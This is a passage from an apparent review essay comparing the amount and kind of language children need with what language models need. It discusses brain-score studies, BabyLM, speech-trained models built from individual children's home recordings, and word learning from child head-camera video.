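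Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, asked whether predicting brain activity well requires training a model on more text than a person gets. They trained four networks of GPT-2's design on between 1 million and 1 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The fMRI recordings came from two experiments with nine people each, who read 384 sentences in one and 243 in the other. They used only recordings from the parts of each person's brain that respond to language, and compared each network's brain score with that of the original, fully trained GPT-2.

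| Distinct words of training text | Tokens processed, counting repeats | Brain score compared with the original GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.13 billion | Significantly lower |
| 10 million | 0.26 billion | Significantly lower |
| 100 million | 1.9 billion | No significant difference |
| 1 billion | 61 billion | No significant difference |

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that about 100 million words may be enough for a model to resemble the brain, which challenges the claim that models do so only because of their enormous training sets. But the network went through its 100 million words about 14 times. In a second experiment, they followed a GPT-2 model as it trained on 9 billion tokens of mostly new text. After about 100 million tokens, its brain score was still significantly below that of the fully trained model, and it levelled off only at about 1 billion. A child's quantity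 of text was therefore enough only when the network trained on it repeatedly.

The brain scores are also less precise than the comparison with GPT-2 may suggest. Recordings of a few people can easily miss a modest difference between two models. Hosseini and colleagues divide each correlation by an estimate of the highest possible correlation, which is only 0.32 for these recordings, so even a perfect score would account for only about a tenth of the variation. An untrained network with standard random starting values scored well above zero, although one with different starting values scored about zero. Both untrained networks did better than chance when their activations were used to predict self-paced reading times, so the researchers gave those results little weight.

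### Learning from speech instead of text

Text is already divided into words, so it is an unrealistic starting point for modelling listeners. Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*, therefore used wav2vec 2.0, a network that learns from raw sound by predicting hidden stretches of a recording. They trained separate versions on French, English and Mandarin, each with about 600 hours of speech. At 150 words a minute, 600 hours contain 5.4 million words, only slightly more than an average Denver child hears from adults in a year.

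Millet and colleagues compared the networks with fMRI recordings of 412 adults listening to audiobooks in their own language. The networks' activations predicted activity in nearly all of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Early Transformer layers best matched the regions that handle basic sound, and later layers matched regions involved in more complex processing. A network trained on the listener's own language predicted brain activity better than one trained on a foreign language, so it had learned something specific to that language.

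This shows that a network can develop some brain-like responses to speech without internet-scale data, text or labels, but the effect of learning was small. Training on the listener's own language instead of a foreign one raised the average correlation by 0.002. In two regions important for speech, an untrained network scored 67 per cent as high as the network trained on the listener's language, and one trained on sounds other than speech scored 87 per cent as high. Across the cortex, scores averaged 19 per cent of the estimated maximum, though they reached 74 per cent in the area that first processes sound.

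Here too, the network almost certainly processed the recordings many times. Training involved 400,000 updates, and a single pass through the 600 hours would provide only about five seconds of speech for each one.

All of these comparisons use adult brains, which have had decades of experience. Evanson and colleagues also studied children. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes their finding that children's brains represent speech sounds early, in a region near the auditory cortex, and words and concepts later, in other regions. According to the review, language models develop in a similar order as they train, from features found in children's brains to features found only in adults'. But two learners can pass through the same stages after very different amounts of language. The review also suggests that the structure of language may lead any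 learner through similar stages, so the shared order is weak evidence that models and children learn in the same way.

### The case for human-scale models

In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that psycholinguists, who study how people learn and process language, need models trained on about as many words as a person encounters. For questions about learning, their reasons are similar to Warstadt and Bowman's. They add that developers of large models often keep their training data secret, so researchers can't check how many examples of a construction a model has seen.

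The argument about adult processing is based on the decline in fit to reading times. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this decline to a combination of large models and large training sets, and conclude that smaller models trained on less text are best for this kind of research. They recommend that researchers build standard training sets resembling human input and release standard models trained on them, in several languages and with tools for calculating surprisal.

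The evidence supports using models smaller than today's largest ones, but it doesn't show that 100 million words is the best amount of training data. Oh and Schuler's peak is at about 1.6 billion words, 16 times the BabyLM limit. A network could process that much by going through 100 million words 16 times, but repeated text may not have the same effect as new text. Oh and Linzen, who also favour limiting training data, say it is not yet known whether training on the BabyLM corpus gives models a more human-like memory.

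Matching the training text to the people in the experiment may be a more promising approach. Oh and Linzen cite a 2026 study by Iza Škrjanec and Vera Demberg, who trained models on specialised text, such as biology and physics textbooks. Training on some of this text helped the models predict how people with the relevant expertise read, but training on too much made the predictions worse. How adults read depends on what they know, and a corpus based on childhood input may leave that knowledge out.

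### Choosing a model without using the reading times

Ryan Cotterell, who co-wrote *Bigger is not always better*, has since raised a more basic objection to surprisal theory, which holds that the difficulty of processing a word rises linearly with its surprisal. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) argues that the theory can't be wrong unless researchers specify a language model, because they can otherwise construct one to match almost any pattern of difficulty.

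The construction is simple. Give each possible next word a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of minus its difficulty. Suppose that only "banana" and "cassowary" can follow "I purchased a", with difficulties of 1 and 2 units:

banana: 2⁻¹ ÷ (2⁻¹ + 2⁻²) = 2/3, a surprisal of 0.58 bits

cassowary: 2⁻² ÷ (2⁻¹ + 2⁻²) = 1/3, a surprisal of 1.58 bits

The surprisals differ by 1 bit, just as the difficulties differ by 1 unit. If "banana" had been the harder word, the same method would have produced a model that fitted equally well.

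In practice, Cotterell says, researchers avoided this problem by assuming that the right model is the one that best predicts ordinary text. That assumption made the theory testable because it implied that better models of text should eventually be the best predictors of reading difficulty. Oh and Schuler's results contradict that implication. Researchers could switch to the copy of Pythia saved after two billion tokens of training, but they would be choosing it because it fits reading times, so its fit would no longer independently support the theory.

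Training a model on as much language as a child hears seems a principled alternative, because researchers can estimate that amount without looking at reading times. Cotterell sees two difficulties. With so little data, the model's predictions depend heavily on its design and training method, which also need a cognitive justification. And knowing what children hear doesn't establish how adults process language. Adult processing might reflect the statistics of childhood input, but Cotterell knows of no independent evidence that it does.

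The second difficulty is especially serious for readers, because a 100-million-word corpus is a poor estimate of a well-read adult's experience, even if it is a good estimate of a child's. Cotterell considers limits on memory a better basis for choosing a model, if researchers establish those limits in experiments that don't use reading times. For claims about adult processing, then, training on a human amount of text is one reasonable constraint among several. A model trained on more may still be useful if researchers can justify it independently.

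### Adult reading and children's word learning

A good model of adult reading may also be a poor guide to how children learn words. In *From Exposure to Expectation*, Portillo López (2026) tested whether the same surprisals that predict how adults read Spanish also predict when children learn Spanish words. The data on children covered 225 nouns that they typically learn between 16 and 30 months of age. Portillo López counted how often each noun occurred in about 136,000 words of speech to children, and used three models to calculate its surprisal, both in a fixed sentence and in things adults had said to children.

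Children learned frequent nouns earlier, with a correlation of −0.59 between frequency and age of acquisition. They learned nouns with higher surprisal later, but these correlations were only 0.14 to 0.31 and arose mostly because rarer words tend to be less predictable. A word's frequency and length together explained 37.5 per cent of the variation in age of acquisition. Adding surprisal raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests.

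One of the three models, mGPT, did predict adult reading. In eye-tracking data from 45 Chilean adults, people looked longer at words with higher surprisal, even after Portillo López accounted for word frequency and length. The effect was weaker but still reliable when mGPT could use only the previous three words. A lack of context therefore doesn't explain why surprisal added so little for children.

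The study is limited to nouns, and its word frequencies come from speech to seven children. The three models were also trained on large general collections of text, so surprisals from a model trained on a child-scale amount of language might better predict when children learn words. But the result is a clear example of a model that captures something about adult reading and almost nothing about when children learn words beyond what frequency already explains. Researchers who want to use such a model to explain learning therefore also need evidence from children.

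## Whether speech, sight and interaction account for the gap

Most child-scale models have learned from text alone, while children learn from speech, among the people and things it describes. If that difference explains why children need so few words, models given speech, images or a conversational partner should need fewer words too. The results so far are modest. Models trained on clean speech have learned thousands of word forms from a child's amount of language, but only by going over it dozens of times. Images have improved models' knowledge of what things look like but not their grammar, and interaction hasn't yet produced a better child-scale model than text has.

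### Four explanations for children's efficiency

Frank gives three possible reasons why children need less language than models, and they can all be true at once. One is the head start that evolution provides. Another is sensory experience, which gives many words a concrete meaning. A child who can see and hold a cup doesn't have to infer what "cup" means from the words around it. The third is social interaction, since much of the language children receive comes from exchanges they take part in, and adults often simplify it.

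Frank's evidence for the social explanation is that chatbots respond more appropriately after developers train them on people's feedback. This is weak support because the feedback comes after pretraining on an enormous amount of text. It shows that interaction can change how a fluent model behaves, but not whether interaction reduces the text a model needs to become fluent.

Frank adds that some of the gap may come from the tests. Psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of help, while engineers often test models on complex reasoning. But easier tests are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since adults pass most of the models' tests despite having had far less language than the models. The tests also don't always favour children, who had to produce yes/no questions while the networks only had to choose between two versions.

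*Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a constructivist framework in which children build their knowledge of language from their input. Its themes include a "language-ready brain", a multimodal environment, active learning and dynamic development. These largely overlap with Frank's three reasons, but the framework puts more weight on how the factors interact as the child grows. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), the researchers think children outpace AI because of how they learn, not how much information they receive. An infant who learns to crawl can reach a new toy, and one who learns to point can get an adult to name it. On this view, children partly choose their own input. The framework is meant to guide future theories, so it still needs models or experiments that measure how much each factor reduces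 the amount of language a child needs.

### Why a word of speech differs from a word of text

Comparing children and language models by word count makes the child's task look easier than it is. Text reaches a model already divided into words, and each word is spelled the same way every time. Speech has no reliable gaps between words, and "cup" sounds different when a father says it and when a sister shouts it from the next room. A child credited with hearing 10 million words has to find those words in the speech before learning how to combine them.

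In other respects, each word gives a child more to work with, because speech comes with intonation, a visible scene and a partner who can rephrase what the child hasn't understood. A word count leaves all this out, so it makes children's input look poorer than it is.

Nobody knows how to convert these advantages and disadvantages into a number of words. But researchers can change one at a time and see whether a model then needs more or less language.

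### Models trained on individual children's days

*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious attempt to replace text with a child's own speech environment. The researchers put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes with 17 infants and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day. The recordings cover a median of 944 days per home. Families had two weeks to request deletions before processing began, and each child will be able to have the whole collection deleted at 18. The researchers found that every household has its own stable vocabulary, which occasional recordings fail to capture.

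Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, used the recordings of eight of these children to train eight models, one for each child. They released a preprint in March 2026, and the journal *Science* published the study that autumn. Software picked out the speech near each child, which came to between 1,900 and 6,600 hours, or 6 to 27 million words. Every model had the same three parts and started without any knowledge of language:

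- **The encoder** divides sound into slices of 20 milliseconds and gives each slice one of 512 labels. It learns by predicting the labels of hidden stretches from the sound around them.
- **The decoder** predicts the next label from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next token.
- **The lexicon** is a growing list of words whose labels the decoder has predicted reliably.

A word spoken at an ordinary rate of 150 words a minute lasts about 20 slices, so the decoder has to learn which runs of labels belong together. It learns very little at first because the researchers kept its learning rate low until the encoder's labels were stable.

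The models received speech in the order the family recorded it. The daily amount rose from two hours in the early months to eight hours from the age of 14 months, to imitate a baby's lengthening days. After each day's speech, the training program replayed speech from earlier days, favouring recent ones, to roughly imitate how sleep strengthens memories. At the end of every simulated week, the researchers tested the models on speech from the following week.

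The models learned an average of 37.5 of the 39 English phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, within about 12 to 15 months of simulated time. Under the fairly lenient criterion used, a phoneme counted as learned once at least 30 per cent of its occurrences received labels that the encoder used mainly for that phoneme.

The researchers compared the models with monthly checklists on which parents marked the words their child understood. They fitted a curve to each child's progress and another to the model's, then compared the ages at which the two curves reached 10 per cent of the 649 words, 20 per cent, and so on up to 90. The average difference was 22 days. Models with enough training data also learned thousands of words in all.

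The researchers then reduced the data for one child, whom they call Coral. With 10 per cent of the daily speech, slightly less than an hour, the model had learned none of the checklist words by 24 months. With 30 per cent it had learned 80 of them, and with 70 per cent about nine tenths as many as with all the speech. The loss was greater for rarer words. With half the speech, the model's total vocabulary was 19 per cent of what it had learned from the full amount.

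Raviv and colleagues conclude that very dense recordings are essential for this kind of model. Their results also suggest that the model depends on the amount of speech much more than children do. Coral's recordings contain about 10 million words a year, more than twice the Denver average for adult speech. Half of that is still slightly above the Denver average, and a tenth is close to Frank's lower bound for children who hear little language. Those children learn to talk, but the model learned no words on the checklist. Dupoux's requirement that a simulated infant be as resilient as a real one is therefore a hard test for these models, although different settings might let them learn from less speech.

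### What the match with children depends on

The models needed a great deal of repetition. With between one and five exposures to the speech, Coral's model struggled to learn words. It did well with 25 to 30, meaning one pass through the day's speech followed by 24 to 29 equal helpings of replay. From 14 months onwards, the lower figure gives:

8 hours of speech × 25 exposures = 200 hours of speech a day

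Of those 200 hours, 192 are replay. To match this, a toddler who slept for 12 hours would have to replay speech at 16 times its normal speed all night. Over a year, Coral's 10 million words become 250 to 300 million with repeats, which approaches the 400 million that a well-read 20-year-old may have encountered. Twenty-five exposures is 2.5 times the BabyLM Challenge's usual limit of ten.

Some replay in infants is plausible. Raviv and colleagues cite recordings of brain cells repeating earlier patterns of activity during sleep, and evidence that sleep helps infants generalise the meanings of new words. Neither finding shows that a sleeping child goes over hours of speech sound by sound, as the models did. The study is therefore more informative about what the speech around a child contains than about how the child learns from it.

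The models were also trained on synthetic speech rather than the original recordings from the children's homes. Those recordings were noisy and full of echoes, so the researchers transcribed them automatically and used a speech synthesiser to read out the transcripts. It used eight female voices for each household, with 30 per cent of the speech in a voice resembling the mother's. This process removed overlapping speakers, background noise and the families' own intonation. That eliminated much of the difficulty of finding words in real speech, along with some cues that may help children find them. The models also benefited indirectly from the pretraining of existing speech software, which had already identified the words in the recordings.

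The 22-day average sounds like a successful prediction, but the researchers had used each child's vocabulary curve to set up that child's model. They fitted three settings:

| Setting | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|
| Parameter updates per hour of speech | From the age at which the child understood 50 words |
| Exposures to each day's speech | Whichever of 25, 30, 35 or 40 best matched the child's progress |
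| When the decoder begins to learn quickly | From the age at which the child knew about half the checklist words |

The close match in the age at which child and model knew half the words is therefore partly built into the method. The researchers did not set the steepness of the curves so directly, and the models reproduced differences in steepness only partially. Parts of some curves are also extrapolated, because parents reported comprehension only up to 16 months and three of the models had just 14 to 20 months of training data.

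Raviv and colleagues interpret the three settings as differences in the children themselves, which combine with differences in experience. But the estimated rate of speech varied only from about 2,700 to 3,800 words an hour between homes, and all the models followed the same schedule of waking hours, while the age at which children reached half the checklist ranged from 12 to 22 months. Most of the variation in timing between the models therefore probably comes from the fitted settings, and nobody has measured the corresponding quantities in the children. Fitting the settings to some children and predicting the progress of others from their recordings alone would be a much stronger test. The order in which the models learned nouns is better evidence, because the researchers did not fit it and report strong agreement with the children's order. But word frequency may explain much of that agreement,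 since Portillo López found that children tend to learn common nouns first.

Finally, the parents' checklists and the models' scores measure different things. Parents reported which words their child understood. A model was counted as having learned a word once the decoder had correctly predicted the word's sequence of labels on 15 occasions, each time with high confidence over at least 90 per cent of the word's duration. The scoring program took the start of each word from the transcript, so the model did not have to find it. Someone who has listened to a foreign radio station for long enough might learn many words by this criterion without knowing what any of them mean.

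The result is still notable because it shows that 6 to 27 million words of speech contain enough regularity for a network to discover most English phonemes and many word forms without any text. The models had no visual input or conversational partner, so the study can't show how much either would reduce the amount of speech needed. It also doesn't cover grammar, where the dispute about innate knowledge is sharpest.

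### Adding images to text

*Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (Amariucai and Warstadt, 2024) tested whether sight reduces the need for language by training matching versions of FLAVA, a vision-language model, with and without images. The models were trained on 10 or 100 million words of text. Images sometimes made the model marginally better at grammar with 10 million words, but had no consistent benefit with 100 million. The researchers thought the improvements were unlikely to come from cross-situational learning, which means working out what a word refers to by noticing what is present each time someone uses it.

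In 2024 the BabyLM organisers added a track for models trained on images and text. Mueller and colleagues explain that the organisers hoped to explore how visual grounding might work in language acquisition. Gul and colleagues report that no entry outperformed the organisers' baseline models, and that there were too few entries to justify a separate track. In 2026 the organisers merged the track with the main competition.

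The training data may be partly to blame. Half of the 100 million words in the organisers' multimodal corpus are captions for 2.9 million images. Because the word limit stayed the same, the captions displaced half of the ordinary text, including 13 million words of talk with children. Captions are also a narrow kind of language, with many scene descriptions and few questions. *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) reviews earlier work and attributes some of the loss in models' grammar to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses earlier abilities as it trains on new material. The models in *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (Takmaz et al., 2025) beat earlier baselines but still fell behind on grammar. The researchers had to merge them with a text-only model to recover the lost ability.

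Images have been more helpful for learning what words mean. Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues reported in 2024 that visual training made word learning more efficient, but almost only when the models had little text. With more text, word co-occurrence patterns sometimes cancelled out the benefit. This is roughly what one would expect if pictures and text provide overlapping information about many words. Young children have heard little language, so sight could matter most when they start learning words.

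Bylinina gave a language model visual information without adding any captions. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which is normally random when training begins. Bylinina took 563,000 regions of photographs that people had labelled with words, passed them through a vision encoder, and averaged the results for each word. These averages became the starting numbers for tokens in the labels. The model then trained as usual, making ten passes over about 10 million words of text. Most tokens in the running text had visual starting values, though these were much more common for concrete words than for abstract ones.

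Bylinina tried three vision encoders with three vocabulary sizes. In all nine combinations, the visual start improved scores on a test of whether a model knows the properties of objects, such as the color of bananas. The average gain was 1.3 percentage points. On the BLiMP grammar test, scores rose in about half the combinations and fell in about half.

Bylinina examined the gain more closely with a test built from pairs such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green". Models with a visual start were ahead after a million words of training and finished 2.2 to 2.9 points ahead in three repetitions. But Bylinina could not trace this advantage to the words that had received visual information, because they were also the most frequent words. When Bylinina controlled for frequency, noun pairs with and without a visual start improved by about the same small amount.

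These results fit the evidence from blind children, who learn grammar without sight. Sight seems to contribute more to knowledge of things than to knowledge of sentence structure, at least in the ways researchers have tried so far. However, the models were given still photographs of unrelated scenes, while a child sees events unfold as people talk about them, so sight may still help children even though it didn't improve the models' grammar.

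Even Bylinina's small gain came with advantages that a child lacks. None of the three visual encoders had been trained on text, but one of them, DINOv3, had been trained on 1.7 billion images. People had also marked which part of the picture each word described, which removes a problem that the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein raised about learning words by pointing. Augustine had described learning the names of objects as his elders indicated them. Wittgenstein objected that a learner who sees someone point must already divide the scene into objects and properties to know what the name is for. If infants can pick out objects from the start, as core-knowledge researchers believe, then Frank's first two explanations depend on each other, because prior knowledge makes the sensory evidence usable.

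Researchers who train models on [video from children's head-mounted cameras] face this problem more directly, since nobody marks the right object for the child.

### Learning from a partner

There is good evidence that interaction with caregivers can shape infants' babbling. *Goo goo ga ga is more than just baby talk* (Adkins, 2026) describes a review of decades of research, co-authored by Martha Pelaez of Florida International University. Infants made more sounds, and more speech-like ones, when caregivers responded immediately, especially by imitating them. This doesn't establish how many fewer words a child needs as a result, but models could help answer that question.

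The BabyLM organisers opened a track for interaction in 2025. Entrants could train a small model with the help of a larger one, which might write text for it or score what it produced. The larger model could have had any amount of training, but the text it wrote counted towards the small model's word limit, and the small model could not copy the larger model's probabilities. Gul and colleagues report that no interactive entry outperformed the models trained on text alone. The organisers merged this track into the main competition too.

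*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), one of the entries, describes a small model trained on dialogue and then with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores for its output. The best version scored 56 per cent on BLiMP, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline. The model's grammar was already weak before reinforcement learning, and the rewards didn't repair it. Versions of the model did better than the baseline at tracking objects in a changing situation, with a top score of 36 against 28.

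In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a small model practised telling stories, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored them. Llama's trillions of training tokens are arguably less of a problem here than a pretrained component inside the learner would be, because a child's partners are also fluent speakers with much more experience. The feedback is harder to defend, because parents don't give every utterance a numerical score, and a score for a whole story gives the learner little information about which word was wrong. Parents also talk about what the child is doing at that moment, which neither model in such an exchange can see.

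Active learning has produced a more encouraging result in simulation. Agarwal (2026), in *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language*, reports that when researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology gave a virtual robot curiosity, it learned language twice as fast and made grammatical slips like a toddler's. This supports the constructivist view that choosing what to explore makes learning more efficient. But one doubling is small beside a data gap of five orders of magnitude, which would take about 17 independent doublings in efficiency to close.

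## Learning words from a child's-eye video, with and without internet-trained vision

Researchers have trained vision-language models on video from head-mounted cameras worn by children to test whether a child's own experience is enough to learn what words mean. The models learn to match common nouns with objects. In the largest experiment, however, the best scores depended on a vision encoder trained on 1.7 billion internet images, and models whose vision encoders were trained on the children's video did far worse.

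### Cross-situational learning

A child who hears "ball" while a ball, a dog and a rug are in view can't tell from that moment alone which one the word names. If the child next hears it with a ball, a cup and a table in view, only the ball is common to both scenes. Learning a word by comparing scenes in this way is called cross-situational learning. Frank, Tan and colleagues explain in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* that adults and children can both do this in the laboratory, where scenes are simple. How well it works at home is more controversial, because rooms are cluttered and people often talk about things that aren't there. Psychologists also disagree about whether learners track several possible meanings at once or test one guess at a time.

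Earlier models avoided the clutter. Researchers represented each moment as a list of words, such as "look", "a" and "ball", beside a list of objects that a person had typed in, such as BALL and SHOE. Contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, lets a model start from the images themselves. Each utterance takes the place of a caption, and a video frame from the same moment takes the place of its picture. For any one frame, the model's probability for the right utterance is:

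P(right utterance | frame) = exp(s_right ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(s ÷ τ)

Here s is the similarity between the frame's list of numbers and an utterance's list, and the sum runs over all utterances in the batch. The constant τ, often about 0.07, exaggerates differences in similarity. If the right utterance has a similarity of 0.5 and the two others have 0.3, its probability is about 0.9.

In the simplest version, an utterance's list is the average of its words' lists, so each time "ball" occurs, training moves its list slightly towards the current view. Balls move the list in roughly the same direction every time, while other things in view, such as dogs and rugs, move it in different directions on different occasions.

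### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a contrastive model on recordings of an Australian boy, Sam, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period, provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The vision encoder had also learned only from Sam's video.

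For each test question, the model received a word and four images and picked the image most similar to the word. The researchers first used 22 words and frames from Sam's video, then 64 words and clean photographs of objects that were not in the video.

| Model | Frames from Sam's video (%) | New photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Sam's frames and utterances | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| Same, with utterances shuffled among frames | 26.7 | 25.6 |
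| Same, with an untrained vision encoder | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million web images | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 |

With the utterances shuffled, the model did little better than guessing, so its success depended on what Sam saw and heard at the same moments. Without shuffling, it came within about five points of CLIP on Sam's frames. That comparison makes it look better than it is, because CLIP had trouble with some of these frames, including those for "floor" and "hand". On the photographs, CLIP was almost perfect, while the model trained on Sam's video was only ten points above chance.

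The scores are easier to interpret as vocabulary. If a learner knows a share k of the words and guesses among four images for the rest, then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

By this formula, 61.6 per cent corresponds to having learned roughly half of the words, and 34.7 per cent to about an eighth. These estimates are imprecise because a network can learn a word partially.

Vong and colleagues concluded that general-purpose visual learning and association are "sufficient to acquire word-referent mappings from one child's first-person experiences". They argued that a learner can make real progress without built-in assumptions, such as that different words have different meanings, but they didn't rule out that children also use them.

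In Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, Jessica Sullivan, a psychologist who helped create the recordings, says she used to believe that learning a word's meaning required specific machinery in the mind, but the result showed her at least one case where it doesn't. Linda Smith, who studies word learning, calls the study elegant but not sufficient evidence of what happens when a child learns. Eva Portelance, a computational linguist, points out that it covers only nouns for physical objects.

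In Science News' *How do babies learn words?* (2024), the psycholinguist Evan Kidd describes the results as "existence proofs" and asks whether the model makes the same mistakes as children, such as calling every man "Daddy". The model confused "hand" with "sand", because people mostly mentioned Sam's hands when he was playing in sand. Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that the words the model learned easily weren't the ones children learn fastest.

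Most of these criticisms concern whether the model learns as a child does, which Vong and colleagues didn't claim. The model's low score on new photographs is a bigger problem for the claim they did make. A child who knows the word "ball" can usually recognise a ball in a picture book, but the model had little ability to generalise in this way.

Vong and colleagues list other differences between their model and children, including that the model saw still frames and went through the data many times. Later researchers have tried to remove both. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) used short video clips, and its scores were about 3.6 points below those of image-based models on the original test, which consists of still images. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) presented the video and speech as a single chronological stream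 and reports that a model trained from scratch could still learn to match words with objects.

Head-camera video also doesn't show which of the things in view the child is looking at. According to *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, infants who hear an object's name during toy play tend to settle on one object instead of looking around at many. The model gets the whole scene, so in this respect its task is harder than the child's. But it also benefits from Sam having turned his head towards things that interested him.

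### The same method with three children

Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the experiment with about 500 hours of video from Sam and two other children, A and Y. They trained separate models for each child, with vision encoders that had learned only from that child's video. Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts.

| Child | Hours of video | Child's own frames, 41 words (%) | New photographs, 60 words (%) | Utterances that fit the view well |
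|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 221 | 51 | 36–37 | 9,320 |
| A | 141 | 43 | 30 | 3,223 |
| Y | 137 | 49 | 28 | 3,514 |

All the models beat the chance level of 25 per cent, so the original result wasn't peculiar to Sam's recordings. A model trained on entirely different videos of Sam scored 57 per cent on the original 22-word test, so the result didn't depend on the model having seen the test videos either. But on new photographs, the models for A and Y scored only three to five points above chance. Training on three and a half times as much of Sam's data raised the score on the original test by only about six points, to 63 per cent.

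Vong and Lake attribute the differences between children to the number of utterances that match what is in view, as measured with CLIP. In many of A's recordings, the parents talk to each other about something else. The explanation is plausible, but three children are too few to establish it. A and Y have nearly the same number of well-matched utterances but differ by six points on their own frames. Sam has more than twice as many as Y but is only two points ahead. Some of Sam's test frames also came from videos used in training, which may have raised his model's score.

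### Two sources of vision

A model of this kind must learn how to represent what is in a frame and which words go with it. To separate the two, Frank and colleagues kept an already trained vision encoder fixed and trained only the list of numbers representing each word and one layer connecting these lists to the images. They could then measure how much word learning depends on vision by changing only the encoder.

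Their data came from BabyView, a collection of head-camera video that includes 2,441 hours of mainly English-speaking recordings from 48 children. It provided 1.69 million pairs of a frame and an utterance, equivalent to about seven months of a child's waking experience at the rate the researchers assume. They used both Meta's internet-trained DINOv3 and a version they trained from scratch on 9.7 million BabyView frames.

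With the largest internet-trained encoder, the model scored 81.6 per cent on 60 kinds of object in new photographs, which corresponds to knowing about three quarters of the words. With the child-trained encoders, its scores were above chance but far lower at every amount of data, and similar to Vong and Lake's.

The internet-trained encoders were also clearly ahead on a second test, which used frames showing 82 kinds of object from BabyView videos that Frank and colleagues hadn't used for word learning. They built this test because the clean photographs in the first one resemble internet images more than they resemble a child's view of a kitchen floor, which might have explained the gap. When the researchers compared each clean photograph with the average for its category, every encoder sorted the photographs almost perfectly. The child-trained encoders could therefore tell cups from shoes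 in clean pictures, but they were much less useful for learning the words from cluttered scenes.

Models trained on video from one or a few children did about as well as models trained on the same amount of video from many children, so sampling more families is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

### The tenth of utterances that describe the scene

Frank and colleagues used Gemini, Google's vision-language model, to classify whether each utterance in BabyView referred to a visible object. Gemini classified 10 per cent of utterances as referring to one. Seven per cent of all utterances named the object, and most of the other referring utterances pointed to it with words such as "look at that!" A comparison with human judgements suggests that the true total is nearer 16 per cent.

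When the researchers trained their best model on only this tenth of the data, its score rose from 81.6 to 88.8 per cent. Removing these pairs from the full corpus greatly reduced accuracy, while removing an equal number of unrelated pairs slightly improved it. Nearly all the useful evidence therefore came from a small part of what the children heard.

A child has to find the useful utterances without Gemini to sort them. Toddlers pay close attention to what a speaker is focusing on, and those more sensitive to such cues tend to learn words faster. A model that learned to pick out the useful utterances would be a much better account of word learning than one that receives them already sorted.

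Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, measured the same weakness in the data differently. They used CLIP to measure how similar frames and utterances were, and compared the true pairs with random pairings. A score of 0 means that the two sets have the same range of similarities, and 1 means that their ranges don't overlap. Ordinary captioned photographs scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and BabyView 0.01.

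They then trained models of the same design on each kind of data. In their test, which covers common and rare nouns, adjectives and simple grammar, the model chooses between two options, so chance is 50 per cent. The contrastive model scored 66.5 per cent after training on captioned photographs and 53.6 per cent after training on 863 hours of BabyView. Giving the photographs the wrong captions lowered the score, which shows that the fit between words and images matters.

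Poor fit probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Even with three quarters of the captions shuffled, the model trained on photographs scored 61.2 per cent, well above the BabyView model. BabyView may have had a still smaller share of useful pairs, but its vision encoder was also worse at recognising objects. This is consistent with Frank and colleagues' finding that vision quality matters separately.

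### Learning curves unlike children's

Frank and colleagues also compared their models' progress with children's. They used the guessing formula to convert parents' reports of which words their child knew into test scores. At age one, children know few of the 40 words compared, although they have already had more hours of experience than BabyView contains. In their second year they improve very quickly. The models begin learning from little data and then improve much more gradually.

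On a harder vocabulary test designed for children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored 48 per cent, and its curve was again much flatter than the children's. The researchers attribute this partly to test words missing from the training data, but 142 of the 159 words occur in the transcripts, so other causes must contribute.

The models saw their data in random order and many times over, so their curves show what models can learn from different amounts of data rather than how learning would unfold over time. Even so, the result counts against the idea that giving a model images is enough to make its word learning speed up as children's does. Children's memory, attention and understanding of other people all develop while they learn words, and the models' equivalents do not.

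### Borrowed pretraining

The internet-trained encoder is a clear case of borrowed pretraining. Before the word-learning stage, which used 1.7 million pairs of frames and utterances, the encoder had trained on about a thousand times as many images.

This changes what we can conclude from the 81.6 per cent, because the learnability argument requires a model whose input is no richer than a child's. Frank and colleagues therefore give a "conditional yes" to the question of whether cross-situational learning works on children's experience. A child's input is enough to learn many common nouns if the learner already has good vision. The models whose vision was trained on child's-eye video support the stronger conclusion that a child's input is enough to learn both vision and words, but only for a much smaller vocabulary.

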